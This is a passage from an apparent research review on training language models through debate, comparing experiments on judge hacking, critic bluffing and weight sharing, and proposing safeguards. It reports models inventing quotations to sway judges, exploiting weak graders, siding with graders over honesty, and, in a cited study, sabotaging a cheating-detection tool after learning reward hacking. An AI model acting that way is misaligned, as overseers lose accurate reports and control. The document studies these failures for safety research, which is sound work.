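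Debaters and consultants learned different habits. By the end of training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. The consultants quoted about 70% less, although this figure varied a lot, and nearly all the quotations in their second speeches repeated ones from the first. The team also tested the models with GPT-4o, a judge not used in training. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51, which suggests they had learned tricks that worked mainly on the original judge.

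Rebuttal contributed surprisingly little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, and 72% when the team averaged its opinions of two consultants who argued for opposite answers. It was right 75% of the time when it read both consultants together, and 77% with debate. So seven of the nine points that debate gained over a single consultant came from hearing both sides, without rebuttal. Single-round debates, in which nobody could reply, led to verdicts as accurate as those from two-round debates. Training models to compete improved the evidence they offered, but the experiment gives only weak support to the claim that an opponent exposes lies.

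It also can't show whether debate teaches a model to choose better answers, because the researchers chose the answers.

### The DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues let the proposer choose its own answer and measured how often that answer was right. They trained a model of about the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had already learned from worked examples but was not very good at these problems. It played both proposer and critic, with different instructions for each role. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen during training.

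The problems resembled those in the US competition that included the secretary's letters problem. Half were for training and half for testing. The judge solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that and soon passed it, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one for most of the experiment. Reference answers served only to measure the results, except in a separate run that used them as the reward.

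Both debaters could reason privately before writing. The proposer's solution had no word limit, but the critic's reply was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The further the reply went over the limit, the larger the penalty.

Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included fake comments from the judge or an imaginary critic, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge also became less careful. Its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it increasingly repeated the proposer's steps instead of checking them.

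With a critic, the fake comments did not appear in late training, and the judge kept working through the solutions step by step. Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 if every verdict is correct and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

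The proposer's accuracy levelled off after about 40% of training and stayed near its peak. Training for too long therefore does less harm with debate. This may be more useful than a higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop.

Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training to look for the cycles that Irving and colleagues had worried about. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the proposer for the first 40%, and neither showed clear signs of cycling after that.

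### What the 45% means

The best accuracy on the test problems was:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Ground truth | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate therefore gained 2.11 percentage points over the judge alone, and ground truth gained 4.67. The ratio, 2.11 ÷ 4.67 = 0.45, is the "45% performance gap recovered" in Kenton and colleagues' summary.

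The direction of the result is more certain than the percentage, which is a ratio of two small differences and therefore sensitive to small errors. The share would be 23% if debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval, and about 66% if the ground-truth run's true peak were at the lower end of its interval.

Even the direction is less certain than the published statistics suggest. Kenton and colleagues give a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Solving one easy problem eight times is much weaker evidence of general ability than solving eight different problems. They also pooled runs that were not identical. The judge-alone figure combines three runs that differed only in random starting point, the debate figure combines four runs with different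 word limits or instructions, and the ground-truth figure comes from one run.

The way they found the peaks may also slightly favour debate. They picked each run's best point using the same test results they reported. A run that stays near its best for a long time has more chances of a lucky result than one that peaks briefly and declines.

Another possible explanation for the stability is that the debate runs learned more slowly. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. Judge hacking would probably take longer to develop under those conditions even if the critic had no effect. The higher peak and the different style of the late solutions suggest that the critic did more than slow learning, but a judge-alone run at the same reduced rate would be a fairer comparison.

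Simpler remedies did not work. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking. Making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell quickly. An opponent that can respond to the particular solution seems to help in a way that these format changes do not.

### A weaker judge and a right of reply

In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then barely solve the problems itself and had to rely on the debaters. Without a critic, the model hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer answer the critic made the proposer almost as accurate as in ordinary debates with the normal judge.

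The result is encouraging for efforts to supervise models much stronger than the judge. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the extra turn made no difference, probably because one critique was enough to keep the verdicts reliable.

The arguments were less encouraging. Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question. Its valid objections were usually that the proposer had copied something wrongly. When the proposer was allowed to reply, it used bold type, capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after this exchange than after the critique alone. Perhaps each side's exaggerations made the other's less effective, but Kenton and colleagues don't have a detailed explanation.

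The word limit mattered even more than the extra turn. In the preliminary runs without a limit, where the proposer's accuracy collapsed, the critic wrote much longer replies and won on almost every problem because the judge tended to favour long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models leads to judge hacking by default unless the designer restricts the players. Their experiment shows that a carefully balanced debate can resist hacking, but this positive result is heavily qualified by the need to find that balance by observing what went wrong.

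### Teaching the critic the truth

The critic's reward stopped improving fairly early, which might mean it couldn't tell right solutions from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues tested this by holding the proposer fixed and training only the critic, this time using the reference answers.

In one test, the critic had to judge whether each solution was correct, and it received a reward of 1 if its judgement matched the reference answer. It learned to do this reasonably well, so the model could recognise correct solutions, even if the debate did not elicit this ability.

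In the other test, the critic was rewarded only if the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to support the proposer when the solution was right and argue against the proposer when it was wrong. This combines both kinds of reward, because the critic has to persuade the judge of the truth. However, the critic improved only slowly.

The two rewards are on different scales, so the learning curves can't be compared precisely, but the tests suggest that much of the difficulty lay in the interaction between the critic and the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely. If a good critique changes the verdict in only one debate out of 20, good and bad critiques earn the same reward in the other 19, so those debates don't teach the critic to write better ones.

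A stubborn judge can't be the full explanation, because the same kind of judge was swayed by long-winded critics when there was no word limit. It may be easier to sway with length than with a short, correct explanation. This is a practical obstacle for a combined design. Rewarding the critic when the judge's verdict is true gives it the right goal, but it learns only as fast as the judge responds to good arguments. Rewarding the critic directly for the accuracy of its own assessment is faster, but that amounts to training a second judge, and it works only where reference answers exist.

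### A better proposer and a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment by another group, which trained the open model Qwen3-30B to debate competition maths problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposer's accuracy rose during training and ended between the results for the judge alone and for ground truth, as supporters of debate would hope. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

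The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it had found a mistake. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. These attacks usually persuaded the judge. With a stronger judge, the critic developed the same habit more slowly.

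The experiment is limited because its main results come from a single run of each kind and the model could already solve most of the problems before training. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is why the other group restricted the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which left artificial room for improvement. But Kenton and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their own work. When they told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the critic's invented errors made the verdicts worse, yet the proposer improved about as much as usual.

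It seems odd that a model could learn to be right from verdicts that are increasingly wrong. But a harsh critic leaves the proposer's incentive largely intact if it lowers the reward for right and wrong solutions by similar amounts. The judge's accuracy can still fall, as these made-up figures show:

| | Mild critic | Harsh critic |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions the judge accepts | 90% | 40% |
| Wrong solutions the judge accepts | 50% | 5% |
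| Extra reward for being right | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Judge's accuracy if 60% of solutions are right | 74% | 62% |
| Judge's accuracy if 80% of solutions are right | 82% | 51% |

Suppose the proposer makes ten attempts at a problem before the harsh critic, and six are right. The average reward is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.26. Right solutions earn 0.14 more than this average and wrong ones 0.21 less, so training makes right solutions more common. As the proposer improves from 60% to 80%, the judge's accuracy falls from 62% to 51%, because there are more right solutions for it to reject.

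Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, makes the same point about judges in general. For the proposer to improve, verdicts have to be informative on average, but they don't have to become more accurate. This also supports the DeepMind team's argument that a bluffing critic is acceptable if only the proposer's first answer will be used.

The argument may not hold if the critic wins almost every time. Suppose the judge accepts 2% of right solutions and 1% of wrong ones. With eight independent votes on each solution, about 85% of right solutions and 92% of wrong ones would get no accepting votes. The proposer would have very little to learn from, and any trick that won a vote or two would score higher than most right solutions. Something like this may have happened in the DeepMind runs without a word limit.

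Averages can also hide a trick that wins more often than right answers do, as in the earlier example of invented theorems. Late in debate training, DeepMind's proposer occasionally declared problems flawed, although its accuracy held up.

So proposer accuracy and judge accuracy measure different things, and which one matters depends on how a developer will use the debate. If users will see only the proposer's first answer, its accuracy is the natural measure of success. If a company will use the verdict to decide, for example, whether to install a piece of AI-written code, a judge that rejects most good code is nearly useless, no matter how much the code has improved. Arnesen, Rein and Michael could report only judge accuracy because they had assigned the answers, so their success doesn't contradict the Qwen group's mixed result.

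### Choosing the best of many arguments

Training runs are expensive, and it is hard to tell which part of a debate produced the benefit. Arcadia Alignment (2026) tried a cheaper substitute that changes no weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique. Each question required over 50,000 pieces of text and cost about $500. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated how likely each solution was to be right, given the arguments.

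To imitate a proposer trained to win, the researchers selected the solution with the highest estimate from up to 20. To imitate a trained critic, they selected the critique that lowered the estimate most, usually from ten. This let them strengthen one player without the other, which is difficult in real training because both change at once. They used 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, chosen because Sonnet sometimes solved them but usually failed.

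Without a critic, selecting the programs the judge rated highest made the answers less accurate. On the visual puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic reversed the harm in programming and helped with the proofs. Adding a rebuttal improved results further on programs and puzzles but made them worse on proofs. On programs and puzzles, debate did better than giving the proposer extra room to think, so the benefit did not come only from using more text.

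Selecting the strongest critique instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference overall. This weakens the case for debate *training*, which takes extra work to teach the critic to win. If an ordinary critic with good instructions works just as well, a developer could train only the proposer.

The null result isn't very precise. The estimates became noisier as the selection became stricter, and the questions may have been too easy to need a better critic. On five of the ten programming questions, stronger critics helped because they were better at finding an input that made the program fail. On another question, no critic could find such an input, and selecting the most persuasive critique made the answers worse.

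One of the programming examples shows how a critique can win without being sound. The task was to find the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. Sonnet guessed a formula that fitted the one example provided. For a star with two arms of length one, the formula gives 6. One critique also calculated 6 and could not refute the formula, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. Another critique put the true answer at 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

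The true answer is 5. On average, the walker visits three arm-ends before it has seen both. The first visit takes one step and each later visit takes two. The winning critique was right that the formula fails but gave the wrong correct value. In the main experiments the judge had to answer in one word without reasoning, so it could hardly have checked. If such a judge accepts any confident counterexample, training would reward the critic for making them up.

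A follow-up comment on the Arcadia Alignment post compares two ways of using many critiques. Averaging the judge's estimates over ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique helped very little, except in programming debates with rebuttals. Much of the gain from writing many critiques may therefore come from reducing noise. A single critique may miss the error or raise a silly objection, but the judge's average estimate over 50 critiques is a fairly steady guide to how well a solution withstands criticism.

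### Debate with a calibration reward

In prover-estimator debate, the critic states probabilities instead of attacking the answer, so bluffing should not help a model win. Guan and Hou (2026) made the first complete attempt to train language models on it in *When Debate Fails*. They started with a Llama model of only 1 billion parameters and later tried versions with 3 and 8 billion. The models debated claims about long stories, and the prover broke each claim into smaller ones.

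Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked the claims in place of the human judge. The estimator was trained on the Brier score, which compared its probabilities with these checks. The prover was rewarded for finding claims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct final answers. In most respects, this design combines adversarial and truth-seeking objectives, although it used another model's opinion as the truth.

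Neither player learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the larger claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator answered close to 50% at every level.

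Guan and Hou conclude that even when the rules make honesty the best strategy, training may not find it. This fits the theoretical warnings about learnability, and the sequence of failures they describe is plausible. Poor subclaims are hard to check, so the estimator's training signal is noisy. If the estimator learns nothing, the prover has no consistent weakness to exploit.

Guan and Hou's evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion, however. They write in their abstract that the agents learned to exploit the estimator or settled into uninformative strategies, but the prover barely changed, so it can't have learned much exploitation. It updated only once every five rounds, or about 20 times in a 100-round run. Training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days. They argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, yet they also list small models, short debates and weak supervision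 of the subclaims among the likely causes. The experiment shows that this protocol is hard to get started, but not whether dishonest provers would win once both players were competent. It also didn't test obfuscated arguments.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single comparison isolates a cause:

| Experiment | Judge | Limit on the critic | What happened |
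|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, main runs | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 50 to 150 words | Proposer improved, verdicts stayed reliable for longer |
| Kenton and colleagues, preliminary runs | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | None | Critic won almost always, accuracy collapsed |
| Qwen group | Llama 3.1 8B | Looser, and the critic spoke last | Proposer improved, verdicts got worse |
| Arcadia Alignment | Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning | One to three paragraphs | A critic helped, a stronger critic did not measurably |
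| Guan and Hou | GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Probabilities only | Little or no learning |

The critic's freedom is the most convincing explanation for the difference between the DeepMind and Qwen results. With the same models and the same kind of problem, Kenton and colleagues saw critics dominate when they removed the word limit. Speaking order may matter too, although DeepMind's critic also spoke last in the main runs.

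The quality of the judge probably matters just as much. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school maths problems against eight different judges, with no critic. The results for the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, were as follows:

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted, before and after | Answers that were right, before and after |
|---|---|---|
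| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Even the best of these judges made simple mistakes. It accepted a solution that was correct until the last line, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41, an error that a critic could point out in one sentence.

Kenton and colleagues describe judge hacking as worst when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. Wang found that a judge's own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones predicted how badly it was fooled better than the difference in ability between judge and model did. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger advantage over its model was fooled about 3.5 times sooner. With only 12 pairings, Wang couldn't formally separate the two explanations, and nearly all the judges were larger than the models they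 supervised, which is the reverse of DeepMind's situation. But judges of about the same size from different families lost between 37% and 85% of their initial resistance to wrong answers during training. A debate protocol that works with one judge may therefore fail with another that looks equally capable.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that the critic also has to be better than the judge at recognising correct solutions. DeepMind's test with reference answers suggests that its critic could meet that condition. Guan and Hou's estimator was right about 60% of the time, so it had little information to pass on.

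The hardest disagreement to explain is about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found no measurable benefit from a stronger critic. Kenton and colleagues, however, report that debates with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone, and conclude that both players must learn together. Their evidence comes from preliminary runs, and the two studies used different critics and tasks.

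The length of training could explain why the two results differ. Thousands of training steps can teach the proposer a trick that works on every question, while picking the best of 20 solutions can only expose a weakness in the critic on one question. A fixed critic might therefore work well at first and fail only once the proposer has learned what it overlooks. At that point, a critic that keeps learning would become worth the extra training. Much of this could be settled by comparing a long training run that uses a capable but frozen critic with an otherwise identical run in which the critic also learns.

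## Whether habits learned in debate reach the deployed model

In the DeepMind experiments, Kenton and colleagues trained one model as both proposer and critic, using a different prompt for each role and updating the same weights for both at every training step. The model learned to solve problems as the proposer and to bluff with invented quotations as the critic. At deployment they keep only the proposer's first answer, but that answer comes from the weights that were also trained as the critic.

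Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether debate training makes the deployed model less honest. Such a test would train a model in debate and then measure its honesty on unrelated tasks. Kenton and colleagues leave the connection between debate training and deception to future work. The nearest evidence comes from models that learned to cheat or to please a grader in other kinds of training.

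### Why the bluffing might stay in its role

Habits learned in debate may not carry over to other settings. The critic's prompt always tells the model which role it is playing, so the model could learn to attack solutions only when asked to and otherwise behave as before. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* calls this a *conditional policy* and suggests that the outcome of mixing training objectives depends on how easily the model can tell the settings apart and how much pressure it is under to reuse the same internal machinery. The two roles in a debate are very easy to tell apart, which favours a conditional policy, but a single set of weights has to serve both, which could spread habits from one role to the other.

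In the blog post about their results, Kenton and colleagues add that a critic may prevent worse habits. A coding agent might discover that it can edit the tests that check its work. If this keeps earning rewards, the agent may learn more generally that the ends justify the means. A critic that points out the tampering takes away the reward. On this view, it is acceptable for the critic to lie sometimes if it keeps the proposer from learning to cheat.

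One of the DeepMind experiments gives some support to the idea that behavior learned in one role can stay out of another. Kenton and colleagues used the same weights for both roles, telling the proposer to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead a weakened judge. Early in training, the proposer made unexplained leaps and sometimes revealed its instruction with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". It soon learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problem properly, because that was an easier way to win. The critic went on inventing arithmetic errors.

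But this experiment measured only whether the final answers were right, and the proposer had an opponent ready to attack its mistakes, which a deployed model giving medical advice usually lacks. The comparison with a lawyer is also too favorable to the critic, since lawyers may argue one side but may not forge evidence. And deploying the shared weights is roughly like calling the same lawyer as an expert witness the next day, which a court would not normally do.

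### Cheating that spread

The best evidence that rewarded cheating can spread to other behavior comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). The researchers trained a model on synthetic documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's production training. One trick was to make a program quit early with an exit code that the test system counted as success. The training did not reward any misconduct other than this kind of cheating.

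Once the model had learned to cheat, it behaved worse in all the other tests. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When MacDiarmid and colleagues asked it to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit to broader misconduct *emergent misalignment*.

Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent on longer tasks. Its behaviour became tied to the setting, as the lawyer argument predicts, but the developers had not chosen which settings the good behaviour would extend to.

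Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is allowed there. Adding one such line left the model cheating more than 99% of the time but cut misconduct elsewhere by 75–90%. A plausible explanation is that permission keeps the reward for cheating from teaching the model to break rules, so it learns only to follow an odd instruction.

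If that is right, the wording of the critic's prompt could matter a great deal. The "Honest Broker" prompt told the DeepMind critic to confirm correct solutions, so each successful attack on one also rewarded the critic for disobeying its instructions, which is close to the opposite of inoculation. The other prompt asked for the strongest evidence against the solution, which permitted one-sided argument but not invented quotations. Critics trained with the two prompts behaved the same way in debates, but the prompts might still have different effects on the model's behaviour elsewhere, which Kenton and colleagues did not measure.

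The Anthropic result may overstate the danger for debate, because the documents had taught the model how to cheat before reinforcement learning began. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a more limited spread outside production training. It also argues that a deliberately flawed model is most informative when its flaw could plausibly arise the same way in real training. By that standard, we can learn little from either study about a critic that has learned to exaggerate in a game where everyone expects it to argue one side.

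### Siding with the grader

The deployed model might pick up a habit of seeking reward as well as the critic's habit of lying. Both debaters earn their rewards from the same judge, so in either role the model could learn to work out what the judge rewards and produce it. A model that does this is called a *reward-seeker*. It's hard to recognise because it behaves just like a well-intentioned model whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

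Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by training two copies of a model on thousands of synthetic documents each. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. Both then worked on a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

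Højmark and colleagues applied this method to two stages of the training run for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader preferred completion | Broke the promise when the grader preferred honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Even before reading any documents, the late model broke its promise about 87% of the time, so it may already have assumed that graders prefer finished tasks. A similar trend appeared in coding style, where the documents disagreed about harmless choices such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the disagreement was instead between users and the company's leadership, the model's preferences changed comparatively little.

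Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen this habit. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

None of these models trained in debates. The documents described a grader that gives verifiable rewards, so adding a truth-grounded reward to a debate would not necessarily prevent reward-seeking. In the promise test, the late model was also very honest when it believed that the grader favored honesty. The danger is greatest when nobody is grading the model or the grader makes mistakes, because the model then has no reason to keep doing what its developers intended.

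The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its training on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo's training was probably much lighter than o3's, so the result doesn't refute the original finding, but it makes it harder to assume that any reinforcement learning will produce a reward-seeker.

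### Why varied training could make it worse

*Physics of RL* gives a simple mathematical model of when reward-seeking should become dominant. In each attempt, the AI either reasons about how to get the reward or just does the task. It gets better at whichever approach it uses, and some of that improvement carries over to other tasks.

Suppose that practice at guessing what the grader wants on one task improves guessing on every other task by 30% as much, while practice at the task itself improves skill at every other task by 2% as much. With two tasks, a round of practice on both improves guessing by 1.3 units per task and ordinary skill by 1.02. With 100 tasks, the figures are 30.7 and 2.98. Guessing gains far more from variety, and with enough tasks it can become the model's main strategy even if the model rarely used it at first.

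The result depends on the strong assumptions that reasoning about the grader improves performance on average and carries over at least as well as ordinary skills do. One commenter on the post replied that task-specific motives might make the best strategies easier to notice and learn. *Physics of RL* itself warns against taking the details too seriously.

Van der Weij and colleagues extend this approach in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) with a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. They predict that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several other motives that training could favour for similar reasons.

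This is awkward for debate, because its supporters want to use it on many kinds of task, including essays, research plans and long records of agents' work. The DeepMind model trained only on competition maths, where learning more maths helps in both roles. Even if that model is honest outside debates, a model trained with the same judge on hundreds of kinds of task might not be.

How common a habit is at the start also matters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics to predict how a behaviour spreads during reinforcement learning:

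d*L*/d*t* ≈ 2*κηg* × *π*(1 − *π*)

Here *π* is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and *L* is its log-odds, the logarithm of *π*/(1 − *π*). The behaviour's advantage, *g*, is how far its average reward exceeds that of the alternatives, in standard deviations. The product *κη* is a constant for the training recipe. If *g* stays the same, a behaviour that starts in 10% of attempts takes about one-eighth as long to reach 50% as one that starts in 1%.

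A small carryover of habits from the critic's role could therefore have a delayed effect. If a model invents evidence in 1% of its research summaries, and playing the critic raises this to 10%, few users might notice. But if the developer later trains the model on summaries with a judge that can be fooled by invented evidence, the habit will become dominant much sooner than if it had started at 1%. In a debate with a good critic, *g* should be negative for the proposer's inventions, so they should become rarer. This protects the tasks the model debates, but not those it later trains on without an opponent.

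### Keeping the critic's habits out

The most direct remedy is to use separate weights for the proposer and the critic. If one model only proposes solutions and another only criticises them, no training step rewards the deployed model for attacking a correct solution. Kenton and colleagues note that this would double the memory needed. They suspect that sharing weights makes the two roles interfere with each other's learning, so separating them might also improve accuracy.

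A version that uses fewer computing resources would keep the original weights fixed and give each role its own *adapter*, a small set of extra weights. For a block of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter of rank 32 adds about 262,000 numbers to the existing 16.8 million, or 1.6%. Højmark and colleagues used adapters of this rank to change their models' beliefs about graders. It is uncertain whether training such small adapters would work as well as full training for difficult maths.

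Training the critic as a separate model may also weaken it. When the two roles share weights, the critic can use anything the model learns about solving problems. A separate critic would have to learn this from criticising, and could fall behind the proposer it is supposed to check.

Using separate weights for the critic would still leave the proposer rewarded for persuasion. The DeepMind proposer used the same weights for its aggressive replies to the critic as for the deployed answers, so a developer who wanted rebuttals would have to train them in another set of weights too.

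Instructions for each role are very easy to add, but they are less reliable. Telling the critic to be honest did not make it honest. Telling it that bluffing is allowed might stop the habit from spreading, as inoculation did for Anthropic's model, but it could lead to more bluffing and less accurate verdicts in the debates. That happened when Kenton and colleagues told the critic to mislead the weakened judge. Højmark and colleagues warn that inoculation is only a partial remedy and can have unwanted effects elsewhere. For example, a model might learn to deceive people whenever a prompt says that deception is acceptable.

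Discarding the critic after training helps only if the critic has its own weights. If it shares weights with the deployed model, the developer discards only the critic's prompt and replies, and the model keeps everything it learned from playing the critic.

### A test with shared and separate weights

An experiment could settle much of this by training several copies of one model on the same problems, with the same number of attempts as proposer. The researchers would then test each copy with ordinary prompts that don't mention debate. They could measure how often it contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, as Ren and colleagues did, how often it invents quotations when summarising a document, and whether it admits to shortcuts in its code. The results might look like this, with made-up figures:

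| Training | What the deployed weights earned rewards for | Lies under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | Being correct | 20% |
| Judge alone | Convincing a judge with no opponent | 32% |
| Debate, separate weights | Convincing a judge despite a critic | 23% |
| Debate, shared weights | The same, and attacking solutions | 28% |
| Debate, shared weights, bluffing allowed | The same, with permission to bluff | 24% |

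With these figures, playing the critic would account for the 5-point difference between shared and separate weights, and permission to bluff would remove most of that difference. Debate with shared weights would still produce a more honest model than the judge alone, so both sides of the argument would be partly right. If shared and separate weights gave the same result, using separate weights would double the memory without making the model more honest.

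The researchers would need about 1,200 questions for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 23% and 28%. They would also need several training runs of each method, because runs of the same method can differ by a few points. They should repeat the comparison with more varied tasks, since the theory predicts that variety makes the problem worse.

A critic that shares the proposer's weights might also be stronger or weaker than a separate one, which would affect what the proposer learns. A simpler first test avoids this by training a model only as the critic, against a fixed set of solutions, and then asking it ordinary questions. Kenton and colleagues have already trained a critic against fixed solutions, but they rewarded it for accuracy or for convincing the judge of the truth. Repeating that run with the usual adversarial reward, and testing the model's honesty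 before and after training, would show whether learning to bluff as a critic makes a model less honest elsewhere.

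## Safeguards for a combined design

Before training with both rewards, a team must decide, among other things, whether the critic gets its own weights and whether the critic's prompt permits bluffing, as in inoculation prompting. It also needs to know how reliable its judge is and how it will notice if that changes during training.

### Before training starts

A debate can't help much if the critic knows no more than the judge, or if the judge repeats the critic's claims without checking them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends comparing the critic with the judge on the developer's own tasks before using debate to assign rewards.

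For the comparison, the judge and the critic each read a few hundred labelled solutions and decide, without a debate, which are right. Suppose that out of 400 solutions, the critic is right and the judge wrong on 60, and the reverse is true on 32. The critic leads by 28 solutions, or 7 percentage points. The standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is √(60 + 32) ≈ 9.6 solutions, so the lead is about 2.9 standard errors and probably real.

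To find out whether the judge checks claims, the team can read a sample of its verdicts and count how often it worked something out for itself. A more direct test, which nobody seems to have published, would be to add false critiques to correct solutions and count how often the judge changes its verdict. Both tests take little effort. But the evidence that they predict success comes from only five pairs of models, and a judge may pass at the start and check less carefully later, as DeepMind's did when it had no critic.

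The team also has to set aside labelled questions that never enter training, because a rising reward looks the same whether the model is improving or hacking the judge. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a small model whose score from an AI judge on factual questions jumped from about 5% to about 95% around the 400th training step. Only 6.7% of the answers the judge marked correct contained the reference answer. The model had learned to use a layout with headings, bullet points and bold type that the judge scored highly.

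The team should draw the hidden questions at random from the same pool as the training questions and use the same prompts, because a model that can recognise the hidden questions may behave well only on those. This is easy for competition maths. For research plans, the team would have to pay experts to assess a random sample, and the experts may not agree. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much one experiment reveals about whether an AI system is scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. Breaking a research question into parts may leave several such judgements.

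A finding by Kenton and colleagues suggests that hidden questions can detect many hacks. When they trained on a fifth of their problems, the ability to win the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from question to question. A general trick should therefore also show up on the hidden questions, but a trick that works only on research plans won't show up on maths problems.

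The main drawback of these checks is that they use labels the team could have used for the truth-grounded reward. Twenty checks with 400 fresh questions each take 8,000 labels. The team could reuse one set of 400, since the model never trains on it. But if the team also uses that set to choose prompts and word limits, the results will gradually become inflated, so it should keep another set for a final check.

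### Rules that restrain the critic

A critic in a constant-sum debate can earn a reward for attacking correct work, and several rules might make this harder:

| Rule | What it should prevent | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit on critiques | Winning by sheer length | Tested in training | Less room to explain subtle errors |
| Reply by the proposer | Unanswered attacks | Tested in training, helped with a weakened judge | More computing, more aggressive proposer |
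| Simultaneous closing statements | Saving an attack for the last word | Only proposed for training | Neither side can answer the other's last statement |
| Penalty for spurious critiques | Attacks on correct solutions | Only proposed | The critic may keep valid doubts to itself |
| Checkable quotations | Invented quotations | Tested with source texts, not as a rule for critics in training | Genuine quotations can still mislead |

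Word limits are the best-supported safeguard, since DeepMind's critic won almost every debate without one. With a 150-word limit, the critic still occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy held up.

Simultaneous closing statements are meant to prevent last-turn attacks like those the Qwen group's critic learned. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time in every round, because an earlier study had found that judges can favour the second speaker. They did not train the debaters or compare this format with taking turns. Even with simultaneous statements, the critic could still close with a new accusation that the proposer hasn't seen, so the rule probably also needs an enforced ban on new objections in the last round.

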